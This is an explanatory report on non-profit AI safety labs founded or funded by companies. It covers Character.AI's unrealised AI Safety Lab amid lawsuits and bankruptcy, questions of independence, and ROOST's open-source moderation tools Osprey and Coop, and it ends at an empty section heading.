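# Independent AI safety labs founded by companies: funding, design and effectiveness

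## What is an independent safety lab founded by an AI company, and why found one?

An independent safety lab founded by an AI company is a non-profit organisation, legally separate from the company, that works on making AI products less harmful. It may have one founding company or several, and the term *company-founded lab* covers both cases. The founders provide the initial funding and, unless they arrange otherwise, choose the first directors. A *sponsor* is a company that founds a safety body or pays a large share of its costs. Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, announced such a lab on 29 October 2025. In the same statement, it announced the end of open-ended chat for users under 18, according to MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025).

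Many AI companies also employ safety staff. Those staff work under the managers who decide what the company sells, whereas a company-founded lab has its own board and accounts and can share its work with the sponsor's competitors. However, the lab cannot change the company's products itself. It can write a program that detects talk of suicide, but the company's engineers must install the program, connect it to real conversations and keep it running, and the company's managers can decline to use it.

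### The features a lab might develop

A *safety feature* is a part of a product meant to prevent harm. Many safety features in a chatbot that teenagers use depend on knowing which users are teenagers. *Age assurance* is any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), divides the methods into verification, estimation and inference. Verification uses a record such as an identity document. Estimation uses features that change with age, such as a face, and inference uses another fact that implies an age, such as holding a credit card. Under the standard, a service does not necessarily need to identify a person to learn their age.

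OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a working system in which a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave. ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm for users classified as under 18. An adult wrongly classified this way can send a selfie to Persona, an outside identity service. When the company is unsure of someone's age, it applies the teenage settings, so some of the harm from errors falls on adults instead of teenagers.

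OpenAI's age model is a *classifier*, a model that sorts content or users into categories. Other classifiers sort messages, images or sound. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) reported that Roblox has released one that detects abuse, racism and sexual content in audio clips.

A *crisis alert* uses a classifier to detect signs of acute distress. OpenAI announced one for teenagers, along with its parental controls, in *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025). Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case, and the company contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification if the team sees acute distress. An example with invented figures shows why people review the cases. Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot in a week and 1,000 of them are in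 acute distress. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of those in distress and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else produces 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real. Without review, most of the messages sent to parents would be sent in error.

Parental controls let a parent set limits from a separate account. OpenAI's version offers quiet hours and switches for voice, memory and image generation. It protects only families who link their accounts, and a teenager can undo the link, though the parent then receives a notice.

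The remaining approach is to train the model itself to be less likely to write harmful replies. After press scrutiny and two lawsuits, Character.AI built one model for adults and a more conservative one for teenagers, according to OODA Loop's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*.

These features differ in how easily an outsider can build them. A lab can develop a classifier on its own computers and give it to anyone. Crisis alerts and parental controls run through a company's account system, and retraining a commercial model requires access to it. A lab without access to the company's systems can publish methods and test data, but the sponsor must build the alerts and controls and retrain the model.

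### Builders, testers, funders and auditors

People use the word "lab" for bodies that do quite different jobs. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates media for families, called its Youth AI Safety Institute an "AI safety lab", although the institute mainly tests other organisations' products and publishes the results. ROOST, a non-profit funded by Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, builds free safety tools and lets the platforms that use them set their own content rules.

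A fund pays others to do these jobs instead of doing them itself. A contributor to Tech Policy Press proposed that the leading AI companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, bring in the first members and capital. A *pooled fund* in the full sense holds money from several donors and lets a body that no single donor controls decide who receives it.

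*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. A testing institute can learn a good deal by talking to the chatbot through an ordinary account, but the kind of audit the paper proposes requires non-public material such as governance records, details of training and interviews with staff.

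| Body | Who uses its work | Where a sponsor's interest could bend it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab that builds features | Product teams at the sponsor and at other companies | Choice of problems: features that would cost the sponsor users or revenue may never get started |
| Institute that tests products | Parents, schools, journalists, developers | Choice of products and tests; timing and wording of results |
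| Fund that awards grants | Researchers and the bodies that employ them | Choice of topics and of grantees |
| Auditor that checks compliance | Regulators, company boards, insurers, business customers | Scope of the audit, access to evidence, hope of a repeat contract |

A builder's bias is the hardest of these to see. Its tools may all work as advertised, and its statements may all be true, while it leaves the sponsor's most harmful design choice unstudied. For testers and auditors, bias depends largely on who picks them, since a company that chooses its own examiner can choose a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, since Common Sense Media had published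 critical assessments of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI before it opened its institute.

One organisation can hold more than one of these roles. A lab that builds an age check and then certifies that it works is assessing its own product, regardless of who funds the lab.

### Four senses of "independent"

A safety body can be independent of its sponsor in four ways. Legal independence means the body is a separate legal entity that can own property, sign contracts and answer for its own debts. Financial independence means it could keep operating if the sponsor stopped paying, and that no payment depends on what it finds. Managerial independence means people outside the sponsor's control choose the leadership, set the research agenda and direct the staff. Editorial independence means the body can publish its findings without the sponsor's approval.

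A lab can be legally independent of a company that controls its funding, projects and publications, as an invented case shows. A chatbot company called Brightvale sets up the Brightvale Safety Lab as a non-profit corporation with its own charter, bank account and tax number. Brightvale pays the lab's whole budget in quarterly instalments and can stop at thirty days' notice. Three Brightvale executives make up the board, which appoints the lab's director and approves each project. Under a data agreement, the lab needs Brightvale's written consent to publish anything that draws on the company's chatbot conversations, and all of its work does. The researchers then find that Brightvale's crisis alert misses a third of the dangerous conversations in their test set. Brightvale can withhold consent to the paper, have the board close the project and stop funding the lab. The lab remains a separate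 legal person throughout, so a press release that calls it independent is accurate only in the legal sense.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets stricter tests. This open letter, signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, covers *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company under agreed terms. The signatories ask that AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluating organisation, that the two have no other significant business together, and that evaluators accept no reward contingent on their findings. They also ask for full editorial control and for funding that would continue after an unflattering result. The funding condition is needed because a flat annual grant is not contingent on any particular finding, yet a lab that hopes for renewal still has a reason to please its funder. The letter concerns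 evaluators rather than builders of features, but Brightvale's lab would fail nearly all its conditions on independence.

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, goes further on legal separation. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* counts the OpenAI Foundation as an AI developer because substantially the same people govern the foundation and the company. The policy also shows that financial and editorial independence are separate. In 2025 Transluce received 6 per cent of its revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations, and it refuses money that would give a funder editorial control. Disclosing these figures lets readers judge for themselves whether the combined 38 per cent is too much.

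Non-profit status also does not determine whether a lab is independent. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour, announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, because it expected to struggle to meet demand as a non-profit. The change does not determine who pays Apollo or who approves its reports.

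Personal ties can arise under all four senses. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, traces the careers and funders behind the AI Evaluator Forum's member organisations and concludes that many of them are closely tied to the AI industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the forum's standard, AEF-1, under which the company must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The standard's employment question covers only staff who work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It therefore misses someone who left last month or is discussing a job there, and Bak-Coleman cites an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. These examples show connections, but it would take a different kind of evidence to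 show that anyone softened a finding.

Of the four senses of independence, the financial one most affects whether the others last, because a lab with full power to publish but only thirty days of money can use that power about once before the money runs out.

### Why a company might found one

Founders state some of their reasons publicly, and outsiders infer others from timing or from who stands to gain. A public statement does not prove that the stated reason was decisive.

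The best-documented motive is to stop duplicating work. Juliet Shen, ROOST's head of product, told Platformer that most of the safety engineers and product managers the project interviewed were frustrated at having to build crucial tools from scratch at every company. Discord, for example, was a customer of Smyte, a start-up that scanned content for abuse, until Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and cut off Smyte's clients 30 minutes after announcing the deal. Discord then had to build tools that Snap and Reddit had already built for themselves.

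This reason explains a joint lab better than one with a single sponsor. When ten companies split the cost of a tool, each of them saves money. A single sponsor pays the full cost, and its competitors use the tool for free unless they contribute improvements in return, so it probably has a further reason to found the lab.

Another stated aim is to give small firms access to safety tools. ROOST (2025) announced its first two tools, Coop and Osprey, and offered them to organisations that could neither buy expensive software nor build complex systems themselves. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, gave a different reason for his company's lab. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* quotes him as saying that the industry was doing plenty of work on AI for coding and too little on AI for entertainment.

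A company may found a non-profit lab partly because outside experts may be more willing to join a non-profit than a company, though this motive is an inference. An academic may want freedom to publish and no stake in the share price, and a rival's engineer can more easily help a neutral body. Common Sense Media recruited a former Surgeon General of California and the chancellor of New York's state university as advisers to its institute, under a rule that excludes current employees and affiliates of its funders. But Common Sense Media was a well-known charity long before it took up AI, so its success is weak evidence that a new lab founded by a chatbot company could recruit similar advisers.

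A company may also found a lab for its own benefit, such as to improve its reputation. It can get credit when it announces the lab and fund it later. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* called the planned lab "a further step toward accountability" and reported in the same passage that the company had not disclosed how much it would spend. This coverage is evidence of the reputational benefit, but only weak evidence that the company sought it.

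The evidence for a litigation motive is mostly timing. *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) noted that families had filed a growing number of lawsuits against chatbot companies over the previous year. The ban on teenage chat followed a suit over a teenager's suicide, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) read it as a sign that lawyers had become involved. Anand told TIME that the timing of the ban had nothing to do with the legal cases and pointed to new research on the risks of chatbots. Both claims are about the ban, and they bear on the lab only because the company announced the two together.

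It is uncertain how much a lab would help its founding company in court. Brundage and colleagues list evidence for use in court as one benefit to a developer of a rigorous outside audit, and a defendant might likewise cite its funding of a lab as a sign of reasonable care. But the lab could hurt the defence if its researchers had warned of a danger and the company had done nothing.

A company might also hope that founding a lab will persuade legislators that the industry can police itself. Legislators were already acting. California had just become the first state to regulate companion chatbots, and two US senators had announced a bill to keep minors from using them. Anand's remarks on regulation are mixed. He told TIME that he welcomed a Senate bill that would ban AI companions for under-18s, and said "This has to be regulated." Three months later, ThePrint's *AI safety can't be an afterthought.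 It must be built into platforms* (2026) reported that he thought safety rules and regulations must come from AI companies. He may have been arguing against legislation, or only for designing safety in from the start.

A lab can weaken the case for regulation even if its founder never intended it to. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly constructed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A legislator who believes a lab like Brightvale's is a real check has less reason to vote for regulation.

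## What did Character.AI promise, and what became of its AI Safety Lab?

In October 2025, after a year of lawsuits over harm to teenagers, Character.AI promised to fund a non-profit called the AI Safety Lab and to ban open-ended chat for users under 18. It carried out the ban. Web and news searches to early December 2026 found no record of a launch, director, budget or publication for the lab. By then, Character.AI was bankrupt and selling its app.

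### Lawsuits and questions from regulators

Former Google employees Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021. By March 2023 investors valued it at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that the founders and dozens of employees returned to Google in 2024 under a $2.7 billion deal. Within weeks Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company, both founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14, and Garcia blamed his long and intimate conversations with the app's chatbots. The parties later settled, so the claim never went to trial.

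The company responded to this lawsuit and the next with new safety features. On the day Garcia sued in October 2024, it introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with chatbots, according to eWeek. That December, parents brought a second suit over a 17-year-old and an 11-year-old, alleging that a chatbot had given instructions for self-harm and asking the court to take the app offline. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported that the company released updated safety features days later. Engineers are unlikely to have designed and tested such features in a few days, so the lawsuits probably affected when the company announced them more than whether it built them.

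Users write most of the characters on the app, which makes harmful ones hard to keep out. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had logged more than 3,000 conversations. It kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. Character.AI removed the bot after the journalists flagged it. Fortune (2025) had also found characters on the app based on Setzer.

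When the company announced the ban, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes its statement, which describes concerns about the content teenagers might see and about how open-ended chat in general might affect them, "even when content controls work perfectly". If long conversations with an artificial companion harm some teenagers regardless of what the companion says, a better filter will not prevent that harm. A safety lab would have to study the product's basic design, including how long people use it and how attached they become, and the sponsor earns its money from that design.

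### What the company announced

Character.AI said it would remove open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025. This meant free conversation with a character, as opposed to using the character to make a video or a story. Until then, the company would limit their chat time, initially to two hours a day. SiliconANGLE put the affected group at about 10 per cent of 20 million users. To identify under-18s, the company would combine its own age model with outside tools such as Persona. Futurism reported that the model would examine a user's chats and connected accounts, but found it "a little hazy" what the company was doing overall.

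The lab was the last part of the package. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* gives the lab's purpose as "innovating on safety alignment for next-gen AI entertainment features". Safety alignment here means making a model behave safely and as its developers intend. AI entertainment covers role play, interactive stories and videos built around characters. The lab was to focus on new safety techniques, collaborate with others and share what it learned.

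Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, said the lab was needed because the industry neglected entertainment in favour of coding. This is plausible. A coding assistant can drop its task when a user seems distressed, but a role-play character is supposed to stay in role, so someone has to work out when it should stop. Character.AI could have studied that question with its own staff, but a separate non-profit could make it easier for organisations to share what they learn. Engadget's *Character.AI to ban teens from talking to its chatbots* reported that the company hoped other companies, researchers and academics would pool their insights through the lab. Anand told reporters that the company hoped the announcement as a whole would raise "the bar for everybody else".

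| Question about the lab | What the company announced |
|---|---|
| Legal form | An independent non-profit |
| Source of money | Character.AI |
| Subject | Safety of AI entertainment |
| Partners | Other companies, researchers and academics |
| Amount of money | Not stated |
| Length of the commitment | Not stated |
| Board and director | Not stated |
| Right to publish without the company's consent | Not stated, beyond a general aim of sharing lessons |
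| Access to conversations and models | Not stated |

The invented Brightvale lab, whose sponsor could block its papers and end its funding at thirty days' notice, would satisfy every answered line of this table. Character.AI could therefore have kept the literal terms of its promise by creating either a body with no practical freedom to criticise it or a well-funded institute with an outside board. Readers could not tell from the announcement which of these the company intended.

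News outlets disagreed about whether the lab already existed. Engadget wrote that the company "has founded" it, while MLex wrote that the company was funding and establishing it. K-12 Dive, a news site for school administrators, wrote that the company would launch and fund it, and Futurism listed the lab among three things the company would do over the next several weeks.

### How advocates and lawyers received it

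Child-safety advocates praised the ban, Bloomberg Government reported, but the announcement also raised questions about how the company would check ages and about harms the ban would not address. ParentsTogether, a parents' organisation that had helped to research the app's risks, called the decision "an important recognition of the serious risks" to children, but complained that the company had not made clear how it would enforce the rule. In *MAJOR Changes Coming to Character.AI*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an advocacy group, found the change surprising and encouraging but said it remained to be seen how reliably the company could verify ages.

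Meetali Jain, executive director of the Tech Justice Law Project and a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, also welcomed the announcement in a statement to Fortune. Jain's approval carries some weight because lawyers have little reason to praise a company they are suing.

These reactions understandably focused on the ban and the age check. The two measures immediately affected a large group, since one in three teenagers had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, according to a Common Sense Media survey cited by K-12 Dive. The lab had no staff or programme to assess, so the praise is evidence that advocates thought the ban worthwhile, but little evidence of whether they trusted the company to fund independent research.

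### What happened to the lab

The company's own later account shows that it carried out the ban, but more slowly than planned. Its new chief executive, Colin Adams, stated in a sworn declaration to the bankruptcy court that Character.AI spent several months from October 2025 restricting under-18s' open-ended chats and eventually ended their access. The original schedule had allowed less than one month. Outsiders can compare the plan with the outcome because the company set a date for the ban and a rule that any teenager with an account could test.

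The lab had no such markers, and the company's later blog posts do not supply any. *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (18 September 2026) announced that Anand was leaving to become Disney's chief technology officer. It describes Character.AI as "leading the industry in AI safety" and names three of its entertainment products, but does not mention the lab. The lab is also missing from the company's statement on its bankruptcy, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), which answers users' questions about subscriptions and data, and from the post announcing the results of the auction in December.

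Safety work continued inside the company. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that earlier in 2026 the company outlined measures to direct users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm towards help, monitor conversations more closely and let users block one another. A company-founded lab might have helped to develop such features, but the company did not need one to build them. An outside body might have tested whether they worked.

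A lack of news coverage and blog posts is weaker evidence than a search of official records. A small organisation with a name as generic as "AI Safety Lab" could be hard to find, and the company could have registered it under another name. A state company register would show whether anyone incorporated the lab, the US tax authority's list of exempt organisations would show whether it obtained charitable status, and the bankruptcy court's files would show whether it claimed money from Character.AI. Web and news searches do not cover those records reliably. They support the conclusion that the lab never became visible to the public, but cannot show whether the company incorporated it, hired anyone or paid for unpublished research.

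The company said the lab would share what it learned, so unpublished work would not have fully met the promise. Sharing with the wider field normally produces a public record, such as a paper, a dataset or a talk. But the lab could have shared findings privately with a few other companies without creating one, so the lack of a record shows only that the public received no findings in the first year.

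Character.AI also lost the people most likely to have built the lab. Anand was due to start at Disney on 2 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Disney taps AI executive Karandeep Anand as first tech chief* (2026). Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026), in *Character.AI破产启示录*, reports that about 65 core technical staff went with him, which cut the company from more than 80 people to little more than 20. After that, even a lab with its own money would have had few engineers at Character.AI to install what it built. But the departures came almost eleven months after the announcement, so they cannot explain why nobody had heard from the lab before then.

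### The company's finances

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, 17 days before the first anniversary of its promise. Chapter 11 is the US procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. Adams, a restructuring adviser who had taken over as chief executive, set out the company's finances in the declaration. Rijo (2026) examines the declaration in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats further figures from it that the news site 404 Media published.

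The largest cost was compute, the computer processing that runs the chatbots. The company spent $13.8 million a month on it in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month, after moving to cheaper processors and adapting freely available models instead of developing its own. Salaries and benefits cost another $19.7 million over those eight months.

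Between January 2024 and August 2026, monthly subscription revenue grew from about $0.6 million to $2.8 million. Monthly advertising revenue grew from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. That month's total of $5.3 million was the highest the company ever reached, but the company was still losing $8–9 million a month, which implies monthly costs of roughly $13–14 million.

The company was already in this position when it promised the lab. In 2025 it spent nearly twice as much on compute alone as it would earn from all sources in its best month. Anyone who saw those figures in October 2025 would have had good reason to ask where the lab's money would come from and whether the company had set any aside, but the figures only became public a year later, in the declaration.

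However, a lack of money does not fully explain the lab's absence. A hypothetical grant of $3 million a year, which might pay for around ten researchers, would have equaled about nine days of the company's spending on compute in 2025. Character.AI could probably have made one such payment, but it could not credibly promise to repeat it for five years, because each payment would have come out of cash that the business was already using up. A single payment made in advance would have protected the lab better than a yearly grant.

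The lawsuits made matters worse but were not the main cause. In a court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny, the company blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, read the declaration as showing that legal costs contributed but the business would have been unsustainable even without them. According to Rijo, the declaration also describes how the lawsuits and regulators deterred investors. A company trying to sell itself has some motive to emphasize outside pressure over its own decisions, but the compute and revenue figures support Koebler's reading.

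The ban's effect is harder to isolate. The declaration lists 12 million monthly users, compared with the 20 million SiliconANGLE reported when the company announced the ban. The two counts may use different definitions, and Rijo points out that it is unclear from the declaration whether its figure dates from before or after the ban. Revenue peaked after the ban, so losing teenage users evidently did not stop it from growing.

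### The sale and the states' demands

Disney made the opening offer, agreeing to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The licence did not include the app. Disney had sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter over Disney characters a year before hiring Anand. Character.AI said it would shut the platform down if nobody bid to keep it running.

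US state attorneys general objected to how the company proposed to sell everything else. On 14 October a group of them told the court that any sale of data had to address privacy and the protection of minors, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. That month 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. On 30 October the judge indicated that he would overrule objections to the sale procedures. The company then filed a model contract for buyers that contained none of the nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The court could still have imposed such terms when it approved a sale.

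On 16 November the company signed a contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, whose $10 million offer would serve as the opening bid for the app. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported that the buyer had existed for only a day when Character.AI chose it. The contract placed no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, adds that the contract's promises about users' privacy would end when the sale closed.

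By 24 November, 42 attorneys general were asking the court to reject the auction. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises their case from a press release by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The data covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. The company's privacy policy had said it did not sell personal information. Some chats contained sexual conversations with children, and in others users had confided in characters posing as therapists and doctors. The data also included the company's risk scores for users it had flagged.

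Those conversations and scores are close to what a safety lab would need. To find out whether a crisis alert misses people in distress, a researcher has to compare the company's scores with what users wrote. The October 2025 announcement did not say whether the lab would have access to any of this material. A year later the company was including it in an auction, and a lab that depended on it would have had to negotiate access again with the winner.

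Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer belongs to Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by a New York investment firm, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). Character.AI announced the result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It denied that it was selling data to a data buyer and said that existing users' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their accounts and chat histories. It also said that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer. This addressed part of the objection that the states had made eight days earlier, but the company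 did not say whether the objection had prompted the exclusion.

The public descriptions of the sale mention no role for the lab. The announcement lists the brand, website, mobile apps, AI models and "certain other Company assets", and the model contract leaves its list of assets blank. The lab's absence from the announcement proves little, because a genuinely separate non-profit would own its property, and Character.AI could not sell that property. Evidence of the lab would more likely appear among the company's debts, as an unpaid grant, or among its contracts, as a data-sharing agreement. When Bot Mutiny reviewed the first court filings in October, the company had not yet filed its schedules of assets and liabilities.

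The official sale notice, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), states that the company was seeking to sell its assets free of claims to the fullest extent the law allows. A new owner would therefore be unlikely to inherit an old promise to fund a lab unless it agreed to do so. If the lab exists and has a legally binding pledge, it might instead have a claim against the bankrupt company, alongside the other creditors. In the company's announcement, Smirks and Pangs committed to maintaining "high safety and privacy standards" but did not mention paying for outside research. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of that month.

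## How does a non-profit funded by several companies build safety tools?

A non-profit with several sponsors can take software that one company has written, rework it so that others can run it, and give it away. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) mainly works this way. It launched in Paris in February 2025, eight months before Character.AI announced its lab, and other companies now run its tools every day.

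ROOST's founders raised more than $27 million for its first four years, or a little under $7 million a year, according to The Hill's *Tech companies raise more than $27 million to build infrastructure*. The contributions came from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several philanthropies, including the Knight Foundation. Some may have been donated goods or work, such as software or engineers' time, since ROOST later described $28.5 million "in funding and in-kind contributions". Neither figure shows how much each founder gave.

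### Why Smyte's customers lost their protection

Smyte, the start-up whose closure forced Discord to build its own tools, sold moderation as a hosted service, so its clients had no copy of the program to run themselves. When Twitter shut the system down with half an hour's notice, dozens of clients lost their protection, including Zendesk, Indiegogo and Meetup, according to About-Fraud's *Smyte Leaves Customers in the Lurch*. 9to5Mac reported that some of them had multi-year contracts. Those contracts might have entitled them to compensation but did not keep their spam filtering running.

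Platforms that use a hosted safety tool depend on its supplier to keep it running, even if the supplier is a non-profit. If a company-founded lab ran a self-harm classifier on its own servers and its sponsor went bankrupt, every platform that relied on the classifier would lose it once the lab could no longer pay for the servers.

Open-source code removes much of this risk. An open-source licence gives everyone permission to inspect, use, change and redistribute a program. ROOST's chief operating officer, Anne Bertucio de Hollembeak, writes in *Releasing and consuming open source* that a downloaded copy of a ROOST tool is "yours to keep indefinitely". A platform that runs the copy on its own computers (self-hosting) could keep using it if ROOST closed or every sponsor withdrew. Being free of charge does not by itself give a tool's users this protection, because without such a licence they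 may have no right to change or redistribute it.

ROOST has also bought a start-up's technology, but this time customers could keep using it. Cove sold a hosted moderation product to companies including Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. According to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), ROOST acquired Cove's technology in July 2025 with money from philanthropic donors and turned it into a free tool called Coop. Notion remained a user.

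The protection covers only the code that a platform runs itself. Coop can also send content to detection services that Google and OpenAI run. If either company withdrew its service, a platform would keep its review system and records but lose that source of warnings, much as Smyte's clients did. If the supplier of self-hosted code disappears, a platform can keep running its old copy, but someone has to fix the security holes.

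### From one company's code to a shared tool

*ROOST in Review* (François, 2025) lists four ways ROOST has obtained its tools: opening up existing intellectual property, accepting donated code, reviving abandoned projects and building new tools. ROOST's two main tools came from companies. Discord donated Osprey, which it had built for its own platform, and Coop came from Cove.

Code written for one company rarely works elsewhere without changes. Cove's engineers had designed their product as a service they managed themselves, so an outside organisation could not run it alone. ROOST spent several months rebuilding it, then released a first version in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June. Osprey took less time. ROOST announced it in July 2025 and released an early version in October and version 1.0 in January 2026.

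Osprey carries the Apache 2 licence, according to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*. Any organisation can run it for free, adapt it and contribute improvements. The licences on ROOST's tools also allow other companies to sell services based on them. Musubi, for example, offers a hosted version of Coop with its own AI features. A customer who dislikes Musubi's terms can switch to another supplier or run Coop itself, an option that Smyte's clients did not have.

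After release, maintenance happens in public. Users publicly report faults and request features, contributors propose changes to the code, and someone must review each change before the project accepts it. *Open by Design*, an earlier post by the same executive, Bertucio, explains that contributors normally settle technical questions by consensus. When they cannot agree, a Technical Design Committee of engineers and safety specialists steps in. People can take part under a pseudonym and need not name their employer, which matters because describing a weakness can expose a company to attack.

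ROOST had few people of its own to do this work. According to its roadmap, as of May 2026 it had received many outside contributions but had not yet hired full-time engineers for its development team. By November more than 50 people had contributed code, documentation, bug reports or reviews to Coop, though many of them may have done so only once. In a generally favourable assessment, *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, Khan (2025) cited log4j, a widely used open-source component with a serious security flaw, as an example of how much can depend on a few developers. ROOST has kept its software up to date so far. Its *Osprey 1.1.0* describes a later release that added features without changing how existing rules run.

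Platforms also have to do work to adopt the tools. Bluesky, a social network, had to connect Osprey to its stream of user activity, write functions for its own moderation actions, build a channel for the results and add a program that carries out the decisions in its moderation console. Kyodo, a messaging platform with a much smaller team, found Coop's documentation incomplete at first, and members of the ROOST community helped it fix errors and reduce storage. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) reports a running cost of $260 a month for six reviewers. Khan had warned that small developers and non-profits might lack the expertise to adapt the tools. Kyodo's experience suggests that a small team with some engineering skill can manage with help, but it offers little evidence about organisations with no engineers.

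### What Osprey, Coop and the shared models do

Osprey looks for patterns in what accounts do. A platform sends it a record of each event, such as a login, a new account or a post, and Osprey checks the event against rules that the platform's staff have written. Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* describes a rule of about 20 lines against accounts that advertise T-shirts. The rule labels an account a spammer if it is new, comes from a country on Bluesky's high-risk list and uses a known spam domain. Analysts can also search past events, for instance for every account that last signed in from a suspicious internet address.

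In Bluesky's previous system, an engineer had to change the program whenever an analyst wanted a new rule. Chang writes that analysts can now create rules on their own. But according to ROOST's roadmap, rule changes in version 1.0 still went through the file-management system that programmers use, which slowed down analysts unused to it.

Coop organises human review of content. It sorts reported or automatically flagged material into queues, shows a reviewer the surrounding conversation and the user's history, then records the reviewer's decision and carries it out. It can also reduce reviewers' exposure to disturbing images. To detect child sexual abuse material, Coop can compare an upload's digital fingerprint with those of images investigators have already identified. US law requires online services to report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC),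 and a reviewer can file the report in Coop.

Fingerprints cannot detect new images, so platforms also need classifiers. Through the ROOST Model Community, ROOST distributes and supports models built by others rather than building its own. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, applies a policy that the platform supplies. Another, Musubi's PolicyLM, uses a platform's policy to score content from 0 to 1 in each of several categories, fast enough for live chat, according to *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026). An ordinary classifier learns its categories from labelled examples, so changing them usually means retraining it. With these models, a platform can edit the text of its policy instead.

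A chatbot company could build most of a crisis alert from these parts. A model could score messages against a self-harm policy, and Coop could show the worrying ones to trained staff. The company would still have to build the step that contacts a parent or shows the user a helpline. Osprey and Coop also worked separately as of June 2026, and ROOST's *Coop 1.0* describes a link between them as work in progress.

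ROOST's roadmap excludes other features that companion chatbots need. It leaves out age verification, which ROOST says many specialised teams already work on, and tools that the public uses directly, which would include parental controls. In June 2026 ROOST announced a partnership with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, on open-source guardrails for AI systems, starting with young people's safety. That project is closer to the problems that Character.AI's lab was supposed to study.

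### Why ROOST leaves the rules to each platform

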